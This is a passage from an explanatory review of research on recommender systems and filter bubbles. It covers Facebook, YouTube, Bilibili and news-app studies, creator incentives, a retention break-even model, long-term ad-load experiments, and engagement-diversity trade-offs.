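The critics also argue that a feed can be narrow because of whom people follow and what they choose to open. These choices and their effect on the feed are unusually well documented on Facebook, because Meta gave outside researchers access to its data around the 2020 American election.

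*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used exposure data for all active adult Facebook users in the United States. Facebook's software estimated each user's political leaning. The researchers classified friends by their own estimated leaning, and pages and groups by the leaning of their audiences. The median user got 50.4 percent of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7 percent from sources with the opposite leaning. About one user in five got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

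These figures describe who posted something and give little information about what it argued. A cousin's holiday photographs count as like-minded content if the cousin votes the same way as the user. Political posts made up only 6.9 percent of what the median user saw, and news 6.7 percent.

The researchers also ran an experiment with 23,377 volunteers. For three months, they moved all content from like-minded sources down the feeds of a randomly chosen half, as far as they could without leaving some feeds nearly empty. The share of like-minded content was 36.2 percent in this group and 53.7 percent in the control group, a gap of 17.5 percentage points. Content from opposing sources filled only 7.2 of those points, and content from sources that leaned neither way filled the other 10.3. A feed built mostly from accounts that people follow can't show them much content from opposing sources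 if they follow few such sources.

People also partly offset the change by becoming more likely to click or comment on the like-minded posts they still saw, and less likely to engage with each post from the other side. Yet the time they spent on Facebook did not change measurably, so the company apparently didn't need so much like-minded content to keep them there. The experiment also had no detectable effect on eight measures of political attitudes, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

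None of this shows how much of the original imbalance came from Facebook's ranking, but a second experiment in the same project comes closer. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, moved consenting users of Facebook and Instagram to chronological feeds for three months. On Facebook, these users saw more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences than users with the ordinary feed, so the ranking had been reducing exposure to both. Users with chronological feeds also spent substantially less time on both services, which fits the view that narrower feeds and higher engagement are linked. But removing the ranking also removes its other effects, such as selecting interesting posts from close friends, so the lost time doesn't measure how much a more varied feed would reduce engagement. Political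 attitudes again did not change significantly.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (2021), the economist Ro'ee Levy found a more direct sign of narrowing. Levy randomly offered Facebook users subscriptions to liberal or conservative news outlets. The subscriptions changed which news sites people visited, and news from the other side made them less hostile to the opposing party, though it did not change their political opinions. But even when people chose to subscribe to an outlet on the other side, Facebook's ranking was less likely to show them its posts than posts from an outlet they agreed with.

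Users' choices also become hard to separate from the software's influence over time, because people find accounts to follow through the feed. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 11.7 percent of the users who switched to the algorithmic feed followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People kept following such accounts after they turned the algorithm off. A chronological feed therefore partly reflects earlier ranking, and studies that use it as a neutral baseline, as Milli and colleagues did, may understate the ranking's influence.

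#### Choosing among recommended videos

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and controlled which ones it recommended. After each video, participants picked the next one from four recommendations. A "balanced" version offered two videos from each side, while a "slanted" one offered three from the same side as the last video and one from the other. In all, 8,883 people took part in four experiments, three of which used this design.

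On both versions, participants with firm opinions chose videos they agreed with 4 to 5 percentage points more often than they would have by picking at random. The slanted recommendations moved their choices further in that direction, by 6 points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. In this setting, the software's selection mattered at least as much as the preference people showed when choosing from it. The comparison is rough, because the researchers made the slanted version more one-sided than YouTube's own recommendations, and because a menu of four videos leaves little room to express a strong preference.

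Slanted recommendations kept some viewers on the site longer and led others to leave sooner. Participants spent 23 minutes there on average. In one minimum-wage experiment, moderates who began with a liberal video stayed 7.3 minutes longer if the recommendations were slanted. In the gun-control experiment, moderates who began with a conservative video left 4.9 minutes sooner with slanted recommendations. Liu and colleagues suggest that the "moderates" in a liberal-leaning sample were somewhat liberal, so the first group got videos it liked and the second did not. A narrow selection can therefore raise or lower viewing time, depending on how well it matches the viewer's preferences.

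Slanted recommendations had little effect on opinions, and the few significant shifts were no larger than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also found that YouTube's real recommendations on the two political subjects did not become more extreme from one video to the next, and that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones. This is evidence against steady escalation on those subjects, but it can't rule out effects from months of viewing or on a small group of susceptible people.

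#### What readers skip

Comparing what a news app recommends with what people open is another way to separate the effect of users' choices from that of the software. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, used six months of records from a mobile news app, with 1,583 user profiles and 17,512 clicks. The articles people clicked on fell into fewer categories than the articles recommended to them.

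Part of that difference is arithmetic, since someone who opens five articles can't cover as many categories as a list of fifty. Park corrected for this by repeatedly drawing random samples of each person's recommendations, matched in size to their clicks. Among the 251 users with enough data, the clicks were still more concentrated than the samples, by 0.082 on an index that adds up the squares of the category shares. That is about the difference between reading four categories equally, which scores 0.25, and reading three equally, which scores 0.33.

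Many clicks also came from headlines, notifications and other parts of the app outside the recommendation lists. On this app, readers' own choices narrowed their reading beyond any effect the recommender had. The records cannot show how many of the recommended articles people saw. They cover categories such as sport and politics, so they also cannot show whether anyone avoided opposing views.

### Studies that find narrowing by ranking

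In other studies, by contrast, the software itself reduces variety. Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, estimated what would happen if Reddit's largest politics forum ranked news articles for each user by the comments they were likely to write. Moving a post from second place to first on the forum raised the number of comments it received by 43.6 percent. Moehring used such jumps to separate people's interest in an article from the effect of its place on the page, and then simulated a personalised ranking. In the simulation, people engaged with a less politically diverse set of publishers, and with publishers more like those they had engaged with before.

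The simulated ranking narrowed the range of publishers, although the conflict argument might lead one to expect a wider range, since quarrels should count more in comments than in other kinds of engagement. This doesn't prove that people read only what they agreed with, because someone may return to the same outlet to attack it. The personalised ranking is also hypothetical, and the study measured the politics of publishers, not of individual articles.

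*PersonaAct* (2026) provides some of the most direct evidence on whether short-video feeds narrow. Zhao, Yang and colleagues trained software agents to imitate two real people. They recorded 1,719 video viewings by these people, interviewed them about their tastes, and trained an AI model to predict how long each person would watch a given video. They then gave the agents new accounts on Bilibili, a Chinese video service, and counted the categories in each run of 50 recommended videos. After 800 videos, the number of categories had fallen by 20 percent for one agent and 40 percent for the other.

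The researchers also tested how readily three services would respond if a person's behaviour changed. Each agent first watched 400 videos according to its preferences. It then watched 400 more with those preferences reversed, lingering on videos it would previously have skipped. A score of 0 means the service recommended the same mixture of categories in both phases, and a score of 1 means the two mixtures shared no categories.

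| Service | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Bilibili | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Kuaishou | 0.27 | 0.24 |

On Bilibili, the share of comedy in the first agent's feed fell from 17.5 to 6.25 percent after the reversal, and music took much of its place, but several of the old categories remained. Douyin barely changed what it showed the second agent.

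#### What simulated users can show

An agent can watch 800 videos with unchanging tastes or reverse every preference overnight, which researchers could hardly ask of a person. It can also behave the same way on several services, so differences in what it receives come from the services. Researchers can run it on a real platform without the company's cooperation. The results of Zhao and colleagues are therefore reasonable evidence that these recommenders change the range of categories they show in response to viewing habits, and that some respond more slowly than others.

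They don't show how many people live in filter bubbles, because two viewers can't represent the users of even one service, and the fall in diversity was measured only on Bilibili. The 40 percent fall also came from the less accurate of the two agents, which imitated the second person. That person watched each video for 22 seconds on average, and the trained agent's predictions were off by 19 seconds, about as far as an untrained model's, although the trained agent did better on a relative measure.

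The agents also kept watching, whereas a bored person can search for something new, follow a different account or close the app, any of which might limit narrowing in practice. A new account begins with a broad sample because the service has no data on its owner, so ordinary personalisation would produce some decline. Zhao and colleagues report no comparison with an account that watched at random, which would have shown how much of the decline came from the viewer's preferences.

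In *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to separate those causes in a fully simulated service built from data on film ratings and book reviews. They told one set of AI agents to explore beyond their tastes and another to rely on the recommender. In one comparison, making the agents more adventurous slowed the decline in variety more than switching to a different recommendation method did. This supports the critics' claim that behaviour matters, although the agents explored because they were told to, and real people may be less adventurous.

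The same study found that adding a few random recommendations did little to help users escape. This seems to conflict with the theoretical result that exploration slows narrowing, but the two results use different measures. Feng and colleagues divide the variety that explorers receive by the variety that passive users receive. If random items made both feeds 10 percent more varied, that ratio would stay the same.

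### AI answers in news search

AI-written search answers raise similar worries, because an answer drawn from a handful of articles might leave readers with less to choose from. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, tested this at *The Washington Post* in October and November 2024. Of 37,561 readers who used the newspaper's site search, some saw an ordinary list of results, and the others saw the same kind of list below an AI-written answer that cited up to five articles from the archive.

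Readers who got AI answers took in a wider range of topics. The "effective number of topics" rose from 4.58 to 5.55 for individual readers and from 44.4 to 46.4 for the whole audience. This measure is the number of equally read topics that would be as spread out as the actual reading. The ten most popular topics made up 36.7 percent of the average reader's consumption, down from 40.7 percent. Readers also took in 69 percent more information on the topics that most people read about, so they had more news in common. These results run against the usual worry that both individual variety and shared news will decline.

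Part of this depends on counting an answer as something the reader consumed. The answers supplied most of the extra shared information, and when only opened articles are counted, the concentration of individual readers' topics did not change significantly. The study inferred an answer's topics from the articles it cited, so a reader who glanced at the first line would count as having taken in all those topics. But the shift towards less popular topics also appears in the opened articles alone, and across the whole audience those articles were spread more evenly over topics than in the control group.

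Readers searched 29 percent more often but opened 18 percent fewer articles per search, so articles opened per person rose by about 6 percent. They also spent 13 percent more time on the site. More variety came with more activity in this case. But people who search have already decided what they want to know about, and the newspaper was adding a feature, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of replacing familiar items in a feed. The result also concerns topic variety at a single publisher, and an AI search service that draws on many publishers could broaden topics while relying on only a few newsrooms.

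### Keeping creators supplied with an audience

Services such as TikTok and YouTube depend on people who make videos in the hope that someone will watch. If a platform sent all its viewers to a few stars, other creators might stop making videos, and the platform would have less to recommend. That gives it a reason to spread attention more widely than today's clicks alone would justify.

In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, Chen, Li and Preuss (2026) work out what a platform funded by advertising should do about this. In their model, creators work harder if more people will watch, and the quality of their content is their ability multiplied by their effort. Viewers enjoy content only in their favourite category, and watching anything uses up some of their attention. The platform can turn the enjoyment left over into advertising, because people who like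 their feed will put up with more ads.

Suppose, for example, that a creator's effort equals the square root of the audience in thousands, and that each viewer loses 3 points by watching. A fan's net gain is then the quality minus 3, and someone from outside the category has a net loss of 3.

| Ability | Audience | Quality | Total gain (thousands of points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 fans | 2 | −4 |
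| 2 | 1,000 fans | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 4,000 fans | 4 | +4 |
| 2 | 4,000 fans and 5,000 outsiders | 6 | −3 |
| 4 | 4,000 fans | 8 | +20 |
| 4 | 4,000 fans and 5,000 outsiders | 12 | +21 |

The creator with an ability of 2 is not worth showing to 1,000 fans but is worth showing to 4,000, because the larger audience inspires better work. Chen and colleagues call the result an "attention cliff", where a creator's audience jumps from nothing to a substantial size once ability passes a certain level. The most able creator is worth showing even to outsiders. They lose by watching, but the extra audience raises the quality for every fan, which more than makes up for that loss, provided the outsiders like the rest of their feeds enough to stay.

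This need for creators protects aggregate diversity, because the platform benefits from having good producers in many categories, but it does not require any one person to see many categories. If a service shows knitting fans only knitting and chess fans only chess, both sets of creators have an audience, though each viewer sees a single subject, like the listeners in the earlier example who each ended up with one genre.

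In the model, the platform shows some viewers content from outside their favourite category, but only from the ablest creators, and it does so to motivate them. The range of content on the service as a whole can also shrink, because the platform drops a category if it has too few fans to give its creators enough reason to make good work. This is more likely when the platform can't observe how much viewers value quality or how able creators are. Chen and colleagues also find that in their model, as each ad earns more, the platform shifts from rewarding creators with outside audiences to paying them money. Recommendations then fit people's existing tastes more closely, and individual feeds become narrower. This conclusion rests partly on the simplifying assumption that people get no enjoyment from categories other than their favourite.

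*The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, also shows a link between recommendations and production, though through a different mechanism. It reports a week-long experiment on a large video platform in January 2021. For a random tenth of users, the recommender left out some of the most popular creators, fewer than 0.05 percent of all creators. These users watched 1.34 percent less than a control group but uploaded 2.71 percent more videos.

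Users who were shown less popular creators uploaded more, but not because their own videos were reaching more people, since their popularity and the response to their videos did not change. Zeng and colleagues suggest that a feed full of famous creators makes competing look hopeless, and that seeing less famous ones encourages people to try. Whether the platform gains depends on how it values an extra upload against a lost minute of viewing. In the researchers' simulations, showing less popular creators was the better policy for several groups of users. But showing a knitting enthusiast ten unknown knitters instead of one famous one adds creators to the feed without adding a new topic.

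Conversely, users' consumption can become more alike without becoming more varied. In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024), Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon define the strength of a filter bubble as the differences between users' consumption divided by the variety within each user's consumption. In their simulations, recommendations based on past consumption drew everyone towards the same popular items. This weakened the bubble by their definition but hardly changed the variety within each user's consumption. Recommending the most popular items in every genre did increase that variety. A platform can therefore choose to increase it, but neither popularity nor the need to support creators does so automatically.

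### Where the evidence points to narrowing

The best evidence that ranking narrows the range of viewpoints people see concerns Facebook. Experiments by Levy and by Guess and colleagues both found that its software showed people less from opposing or politically mixed sources than their subscriptions and friendships would have supplied. This added to people's strong tendency to associate with like-minded people, and Liu and colleagues cite research that attributes most of Facebook's like-minded content to causes other than personalisation. Reddit's politics forum would probably narrow too if it adopted personalised ranking, though that result comes from a model.

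X fits the filter-bubble account less well. Its ranking made feeds angrier and more partisan and promoted conservative posts, distorting political debate more than surrounding users with views they share. For YouTube, the evidence is against the claim that recommendations grow steadily more extreme on the two subjects tested, but it also shows that one-sided recommendations change what people watch.

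The case that feeds narrow the range of topics people see is strongest for short-video services, where the software chooses nearly everything a person sees. But the evidence there is also the least secure, because the measured decline in topic diversity comes from two simulated viewers on Bilibili. On the news app that Park studied, people read a narrower range of topics than the app recommended, and at *The Washington Post* a new kind of search broadened the range of topics that reached readers.

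Engagement therefore does not always require a narrow feed. Facebook users spent about as much time on the service after losing a third of their like-minded content, and Twitter gained time by showing people political tweets they did not want. But most of the variety that engagement rewards is either other things a person already enjoys or the most provocative posts from their opponents.

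## The argument that a patient platform would diversify

Some writers accept that a more varied feed loses clicks but still think a profit-seeking platform would choose it. A user who gets bored and leaves makes no future visits. A firm that counts those lost visits might therefore accept less revenue now to keep more users. Toriumi and Yamamoto make this argument. Besides their own data from the Japanese news app Gunosy, they point to Spotify and to a recommendation service with billions of users, where people with more varied consumption were also more likely to stay.

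Strauss, Yang and Mazzucato (2026), in *"Rich-Get-Richer"?*, make a similar case for promoting less popular content. They argue that looking beyond proven hits gives up some immediate profit, but that a firm under pressure to raise engagement every quarter can end up with less new content and less engagement in the long run. Their data concern creators' earnings and don't test this claim. The claim also concerns aggregate diversity, not the variety of any one person's feed.

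### The value of a user over time

Suppose an active user brings in revenue r each week and has a chance s of still being active the following week. Firms usually value later income less than present income, so each week of delay multiplies the value of revenue by a discount factor β between 0 and 1. If β is 1, the firm values a dollar next week as much as a dollar today, and if β is 0, it counts only this week's revenue.

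The first week brings in r. The second is worth βsr on average, the third (βs)²r, and so on. The user's lifetime value, V, is the sum:

V = r + βsr + (βs)²r + ...

Everything after the first term is the whole series again, multiplied by βs. So V = r + βsV, which gives

V = r / (1 − βs)

If 95 percent of users stay each week, the average user stays for 20 weeks. At $1 of revenue a week, with no discounting, that user is worth $20.

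Now suppose a varied feed lowers weekly revenue by a share d and changes the chance of staying from s to s′. The varied feed is worth more if

(1 − d) r / (1 − βs′) > r / (1 − βs)

The revenue r cancels out, and rearranging gives the break-even rule:

d < β(s′ − s) / (1 − βs)

Without discounting, the right-hand side is the proportion of departures that variety prevents. If variety cuts weekly departures from 5 percent of users to 4 percent, it prevents a fifth of them, and the firm can afford to lose up to a fifth of its weekly revenue per user. The same limit applies to a service where variety cuts weekly departures from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. A loyal audience doesn't by itself weaken the case for variety, because each user the firm keeps brings in revenue for longer.

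### A worked case

In the earlier example, replacing three items in ten with a less popular topic reduced clicks by 10 percent. Suppose revenue falls in proportion, from 1.00 to 0.90 a week for each active user, but weekly retention rises from 95 to 96 percent. Without discounting, a user with the narrow feed is worth 1.00 / 0.05 = 20, and a user with the varied feed is worth 0.90 / 0.04 = 22.5. The varied feed is worth 12.5 percent more, although this advantage takes a long time to appear.

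| Total revenue per starting user | Narrow feed | Varied feed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 2 weeks | 1.95 | 1.76 | −9.5% |
| After 13 weeks | 9.73 | 9.27 | −4.8% |
| After 26 weeks | 14.73 | 14.72 | −0.1% |
| After 27 weeks | 14.99 | 15.03 | +0.2% |
| After 52 weeks | 18.61 | 19.81 | +6.4% |
| With no time limit | 20.00 | 22.50 | +12.5% |

In a two-week test, the varied feed would earn about 9.5 percent less, because better retention would have had little time to add users. From week 12 its weekly revenue is higher, because enough additional users have stayed to outweigh the lower revenue per user. Its total revenue moves ahead only in week 27, once it has made up the earlier shortfall.

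These rates describe a service that loses users quickly. At 95 percent weekly retention, only 7 percent of the original users remain after a year. If retention rose from 99 to 99.2 percent, the varied feed would again be worth 12.5 percent more in the end, but its total revenue would not move ahead until week 131, after about two and a half years. Established services with loyal users may therefore have as much to gain from variety as others, but they have to wait much longer for it.

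### What the argument needs

The result depends on the assumptions. The table shows the largest weekly revenue loss worth accepting in five cases, and which feed is worth more if the loss is 10 percent.

| Assumption | Largest acceptable loss | Better feed at a 10% loss |
|---|---|---|
| Retention rises from 95% to 96%, no discounting | 20% | Varied |
| Same, with future income discounted by 10% a year | 19.3% | Varied |
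| Same, with future income discounted by 10% a week (β = 0.9) | 6.2% | Narrow |
| Users rarely leave, and retention rises from 99% to 99.05% | 5% | Narrow |
| Variety has no effect on retention | 0% | Narrow |

Above all, variety itself must cause people to stay. Keen users may both read widely and stay longer, so a correlation between the two isn't enough. The evidence must also concern the kind of variety the platform would add, whether of topics or viewpoints. If variety drives people away and retention falls from 95 to 94 percent, the varied feed has to earn 20 percent more each week to break even.

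The argument also assumes that users bored by a narrow feed are able and willing to leave. Someone whose friends and photographs are all on one service may put up with a dull feed for years, but might open the app less often, which would gradually reduce the narrow feed's revenue. The d in the formula therefore has to be the lasting difference in revenue, which the difference in the first two weeks may predict poorly.

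Ordinary interest rates make little difference. In the worked case, the narrow feed wins only if β falls below about 0.952, at which point a dollar a year from now is worth about 8 cents today. Few investors are that impatient, but a manager whose bonus depends only on this quarter's revenue may be. That manager counts thirteen weeks in full and ignores the rest, and after thirteen weeks the varied feed is nearly 5 percent behind. Even a patient firm has to detect the gain, which is difficult because it arrives so slowly.

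The formula also treats every departure as permanent. Suppose instead that 5 percent of lapsed users return each week. Departures and returns then balance when 50 percent of everyone who joined is active under the narrow feed, or about 56 percent under the varied one. The varied feed earns only 0.90 a week for each active user, so both feeds eventually earn 0.50 a week per person who joined, and the varied feed never quite makes up its early losses. If more than 5 percent of lapsed users return each week, the narrow feed earns more every week in the long run.

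Even when variety is profitable on average, it may not be profitable for every user. Suppose variety raises retention from 95 to 97 percent for half the users and leaves it unchanged for the others, so that average retention is still 96 percent. Giving everyone a varied feed is worth 24 per user, but giving the first half a varied feed and the others a narrow one is worth 25. A patient firm that could tell the two groups apart would leave half its users with narrow feeds.

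Firms already make such estimates for individual users in advertising. According to *A Large Scale Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimation Framework and Its Applications* (2025), Snap, the company behind Snapchat, runs experiments in which some users don't see certain types of ads. It uses the results to estimate how much each type reduces each person's activity. The company can then adjust how much it values showing an ad to each user, to try to earn more in the long term.

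### Google and the cost of too many ads

Google faced a similar choice between present and future revenue in the early 2010s. Showing more ads beside search results raises revenue immediately, but people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them. Google's researchers called this "ads blindness" and the opposite effect, when good ads make people more willing to click, "ads sightedness". If a search engine shows 10 percent more ads and its users gradually become 12 percent less likely to click on each one, revenue rises by 10 percent at first but eventually falls to about 3 percent below where it started.

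Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang measured this learning separately from the immediate effect of the extra ads (*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, 2015). They kept one group of users on a changed version of the search page, usually for about three months. They then showed that group and a control group identical pages, so any remaining difference in how often the groups clicked on ads came from what users had learned earlier.

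This method gave an answer only after the test had ended. To track the learning during the test, the team also showed the changed page each day to a new random sample of people who normally saw the ordinary one. Both this sample and the long-term group saw the same version that day, but the long-term group had been seeing it for longer. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved gradually to a new stable level.

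*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes the learning to the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked on, meaning how relevant the ads were and how good the pages they linked to were. The team used these findings to predict long-term effects from short-term measurements.

Google changed its advertising system as a result. In 2011 it altered the formula that decides which search ads appear and in what order, to account for an ad's long-term effect on users. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, but they don't give revenue figures.

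In this case, a large advertising company gave up immediate revenue. It is an imperfect precedent for the retention argument, because the people in these studies could become less valuable to Google without leaving, by continuing to search but ignoring the ads. In the formula, the change was in r, not s. The whole industry also did not move towards fewer ads, as Meta's recent increases show.

### Later experiments with advertising

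A longer experiment on Pandora, an American music streaming service, did measure whether people left. Goli, Huang and colleagues (*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, 2024) assigned almost 35 million listeners to different numbers of ads for 21 months, starting in June 2014. The groups heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour on average. By the final month, each additional ad per hour had reduced listening by 2.1 percent.

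The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off, and a test lasting only a month or two could have underestimated it by a factor of three. About 40 percent of the lost listening came from people who no longer used Pandora in the final month, 42 percent from people listening on fewer days, and 18 percent from people listening for fewer hours on the days they did listen. A calculation based only on retention would therefore have missed more than half of the loss.

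A slow effect changes the decision only if it outweighs the immediate gain, and here even the full loss of listening was small compared with the additional advertising. The group with the most ads heard 38 percent more per hour than the control group and listened for about 3 percent fewer hours, so it still heard roughly a third more ads in total. Extra ads also led more people to pay for the ad-free version. If advertisers paid the same price per ad, a manager who looked only at the first month would have badly underestimated how much listening the extra ads would lose, but would still have been right to show them.

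Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) found a similar delay in another Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months. Listening took over a year to settle after a change in the number of ads, while subscriptions took less than six months. In *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026), engagement with a search service fell as the number of ads rose. With the most ads, it kept falling from day to day, so a short test would be most misleading there.

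Facebook users seem to be harder to drive away. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 American users and gave some of them a browser extension that hid 82 percent of their ads. Those users' time on Facebook rose by only 6 percent over six weeks. The effect on overall engagement remained small over 19 weeks, and the researchers found little evidence that changing the ads affected use of rival services.

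Facebook's own records cover a much longer period, because the company has kept a small random group of users almost entirely free of ads since 2013. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, found that in 2022 people who saw ads spent 9.4 percent less time on Facebook than this group. But both groups wanted about the same payment to give up the service for a month, with medians of $31.04 and $31.95. If narrow feeds bother Facebook users as little as ads do, few people will leave because of them, so more variety would do little for retention.

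Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, apply the same reasoning to services such as ChatGPT, which can put ads in their answers. Their model compares the revenue from an ad now with the discounted value of keeping the user, including the chance that the user will eventually pay for a subscription. Firms in the model show fewer ads when they are more patient or face stronger rivals. If users' past experience has no effect on whether they stay and subscriptions add no value, the firm chooses whatever pays most immediately. In simulations, showing ads all the time earned money early but shrank the user base, and removing the ads later didn't recover everything the firm had lost. The model assumes that ads drive users away, so these results can't confirm that they do.

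### Changes to content that paid off later

Experiments with content are closer to the question of variety. For *Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026), Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues brought together 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities to discuss how the effects of product changes develop. The participants largely agreed that a change that looks harmful in a short test rarely turns out to be beneficial later, or the reverse. They named changes to content quality as one of the exceptions, and the paper gives several examples:

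- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Viewing time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group.
- Facebook weakened the quality rules in its ranking for a random group of users, including those against clickbait. After a month the group saw about 0.4 percent more posts and other items, and was more active by most measures. After two years it was less active overall.
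- Facebook sent some users only the most relevant notifications. Their time on the service fell at first but was higher than the control group's after a year. The company's analysts, quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023), said that users' behaviour simply took a long time to change.

These cases follow the same pattern as the worked example, with an early loss and a later gain, or the reverse when Facebook weakened its rules. The pattern therefore occurs on real services, but if it is as rare as the participants believe, a platform needs specific evidence that increasing variety would produce it. In all three cases, the better long-term result came from showing people less low-quality or irrelevant material. That does not necessarily make a feed more varied, since a feed without clickbait can still be entirely about football.

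## How much engagement a platform loses by diversifying

The break-even rule gives the largest loss a patient platform could accept. Estimates of the actual loss vary widely. More variety raised engagement in some tests but cut clicks by almost half in another. Much of the difference comes from how varied the feed already was and how appealing the added items were.

### What Spotify gained by personalising podcasts

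The Spotify figures mentioned earlier come from a two-week experiment in April and May 2019. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, studied 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on the service. The app's home screen showed each of them a shelf of ten podcasts. For about half of them, selected at random, a neural network chose the ten based on the person's music listening and demographics. The others saw the ten podcasts most popular with users of the same gender, age group and country.

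Personalisation raised podcast streams by 28.90 percent. Among people who played at least one podcast, the personalised group had 11.51 percent lower individual diversity, measured as entropy across 13 categories. Aggregate diversity was 5.96 percent higher. Holtz and colleagues based the aggregate figure on how far each listener's mix of categories differed from the average mix, so the increase means listeners became less alike in the categories they played. Listening also spread more evenly over the thousand most popular podcasts.

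The personalised shelf produced 29 percent more listening and 12 percent less variety, but these figures measure the effect of personalising, not how much listening Spotify would lose by adding variety. Spotify designed both shelves only to get people to listen, and the popular shelf took much less account of individual taste. A jazz fan may have ignored ten popular comedy and crime shows because they were a poor match, however varied they were. To measure the loss from adding variety, Spotify would have had to start with the personalised shelf, replace two or three of the ten podcasts with good matches from other categories, and count the streams it lost. If the replacements were nearly as appealing, most of the 29 percent gain would remain.

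The fall in individual diversity is also less certain than the rise in streams. Personalisation increased the number of people who played any podcast by 36 percent, and these additional listeners may differ from those who would have listened anyway. Someone who plays a single podcast with one category label has an entropy of zero, so many new listeners trying one show each would lower average diversity even if nobody's listening became narrower.

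Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect of the personalised shelf on people who would have played a podcast whether they saw that shelf or the popular one. These people's listening also became less varied, with entropy falling by about 0.07 on a scale where the average listener scored about 0.6. Yet they played slightly fewer podcasts than they would have with the popular shelf. All the extra listening came from people who played podcasts only because they saw the personalised shelf. These estimates assume that age, gender and account age are enough to predict who would have listened with either shelf.

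The effects shrank quickly once the experiment ended, and some disappeared. Two weeks of personalised suggestions apparently did little to change what people chose later.

### A model of the price of variety

*Optimal Engagement-Diversity Tradeoffs in Social Media* (Baumann, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) calculates how much engagement a platform must give up, compared with the feed that produces the most, to guarantee every user some variety.

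In their model of a network like Twitter, posts come in T types, and each user has a fixed probability of retweeting a post of each type. Users see posts from two sources in every round: retweets by the accounts they follow, and posts that the platform adds. The platform can add one unit of posts per user per round and divide it among the types as it likes. For each type,

posts seen next round = A × posts seen this round + b

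where b is what the platform adds for each user, and A is a table of how likely posts are to pass from one user to another. Because people retweet only some of what they see, the numbers settle at a steady level. Engagement is the expected number of retweets at that level.

A platform that maximizes only engagement shows each user a single type of content, the one that will lead to the most retweets by that user and by others further along the network. The user's feed then resembles the all-football screen in the earlier example.

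A feed has δ-diversity (delta-diversity) if every user sees at least δ posts of every type in each round. With δ = 0.05, each user sees at least five posts of every type for every hundred that the platform adds. A platform can always achieve a δ of up to 1/T by giving every type an equal share. The cost of δ-diversity is the proportion of engagement lost compared with the feed that has no such requirement. Baumann and colleagues prove that

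cost ≤ min{Tδ(1 − α/β), (T − 1)δ}

Here α is a lower bound on every user's average retweet probability across the types, and β is an upper bound on all the retweet probabilities. The ratio α/β is close to 1 if everyone likes all the types about equally. It is low if people care about only one type, or if some users retweet far more than others.

With four types, a δ of 0.05 and an α/β of 0.5, the first expression is 4 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.10 and the second is 3 × 0.05 = 0.15. The smaller one applies, so the platform loses at most 10 percent of its engagement.

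A user who follows nobody shows where the 10 percent comes from. Suppose this user retweets posts of a favourite type with probability 0.12 and posts of the other three with probability 0.04. The average is 0.06, half of the maximum. If the platform adds only the favourite type, it gets 0.12 retweets per round. If it gives 5 percent of the posts to each of the other three types, it gets

0.85 × 0.12 + 0.15 × 0.04 = 0.108

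which is 10 percent less. The second expression in the bound covers the case where the three other types earn no retweets at all, so that 15 percent of the posts are wasted.

The bound is easy to prove for users who follow nobody. Baumann and colleagues' main contribution is showing that it still holds however people are connected. Connections can also reduce the engagement a platform loses by adding variety. If the accounts someone follows already supply 0.02 posts of a type per round, the platform has to add only 0.03 to reach 0.05.

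### What variety would have cost on Twitter

To see how engagement losses compare with this worst case, Baumann and colleagues applied the model to Twitter data from two weeks in 2016, one after a Senate filibuster over gun control and the other after a Supreme Court ruling on abortion. The abortion data cover 7,284 users, who on average followed about 258 others in the sample. A clustering algorithm sorted the 2,000 most common hashtags into four types by which ones appeared together. The researchers then estimated retweet probabilities by comparing how often each user retweeted a type with how often it appeared in posts from accounts they followed.

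With these original probabilities, giving up 5 percent of engagement allowed a δ of only about 0.03, which means each user could count on about three posts of each type for every hundred the platform added. That is about 12 percent of the 0.25 guaranteed by dividing the feed equally among the four types. Giving up 10 percent of engagement raised δ to about 0.07. In the gun-control data, which had five types, giving up 5 percent allowed a δ of about 0.025.

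Even so, this is better than the worst case, in which a δ of 0.03 would reduce engagement by 9 percent. The trade-off also improved when the researchers assumed that people retweet more, because less popular types then travel further through the network without the platform's help. With the highest retweet probabilities they tried, the platform could reach a δ of at least 0.06 for the same 5 percent loss.

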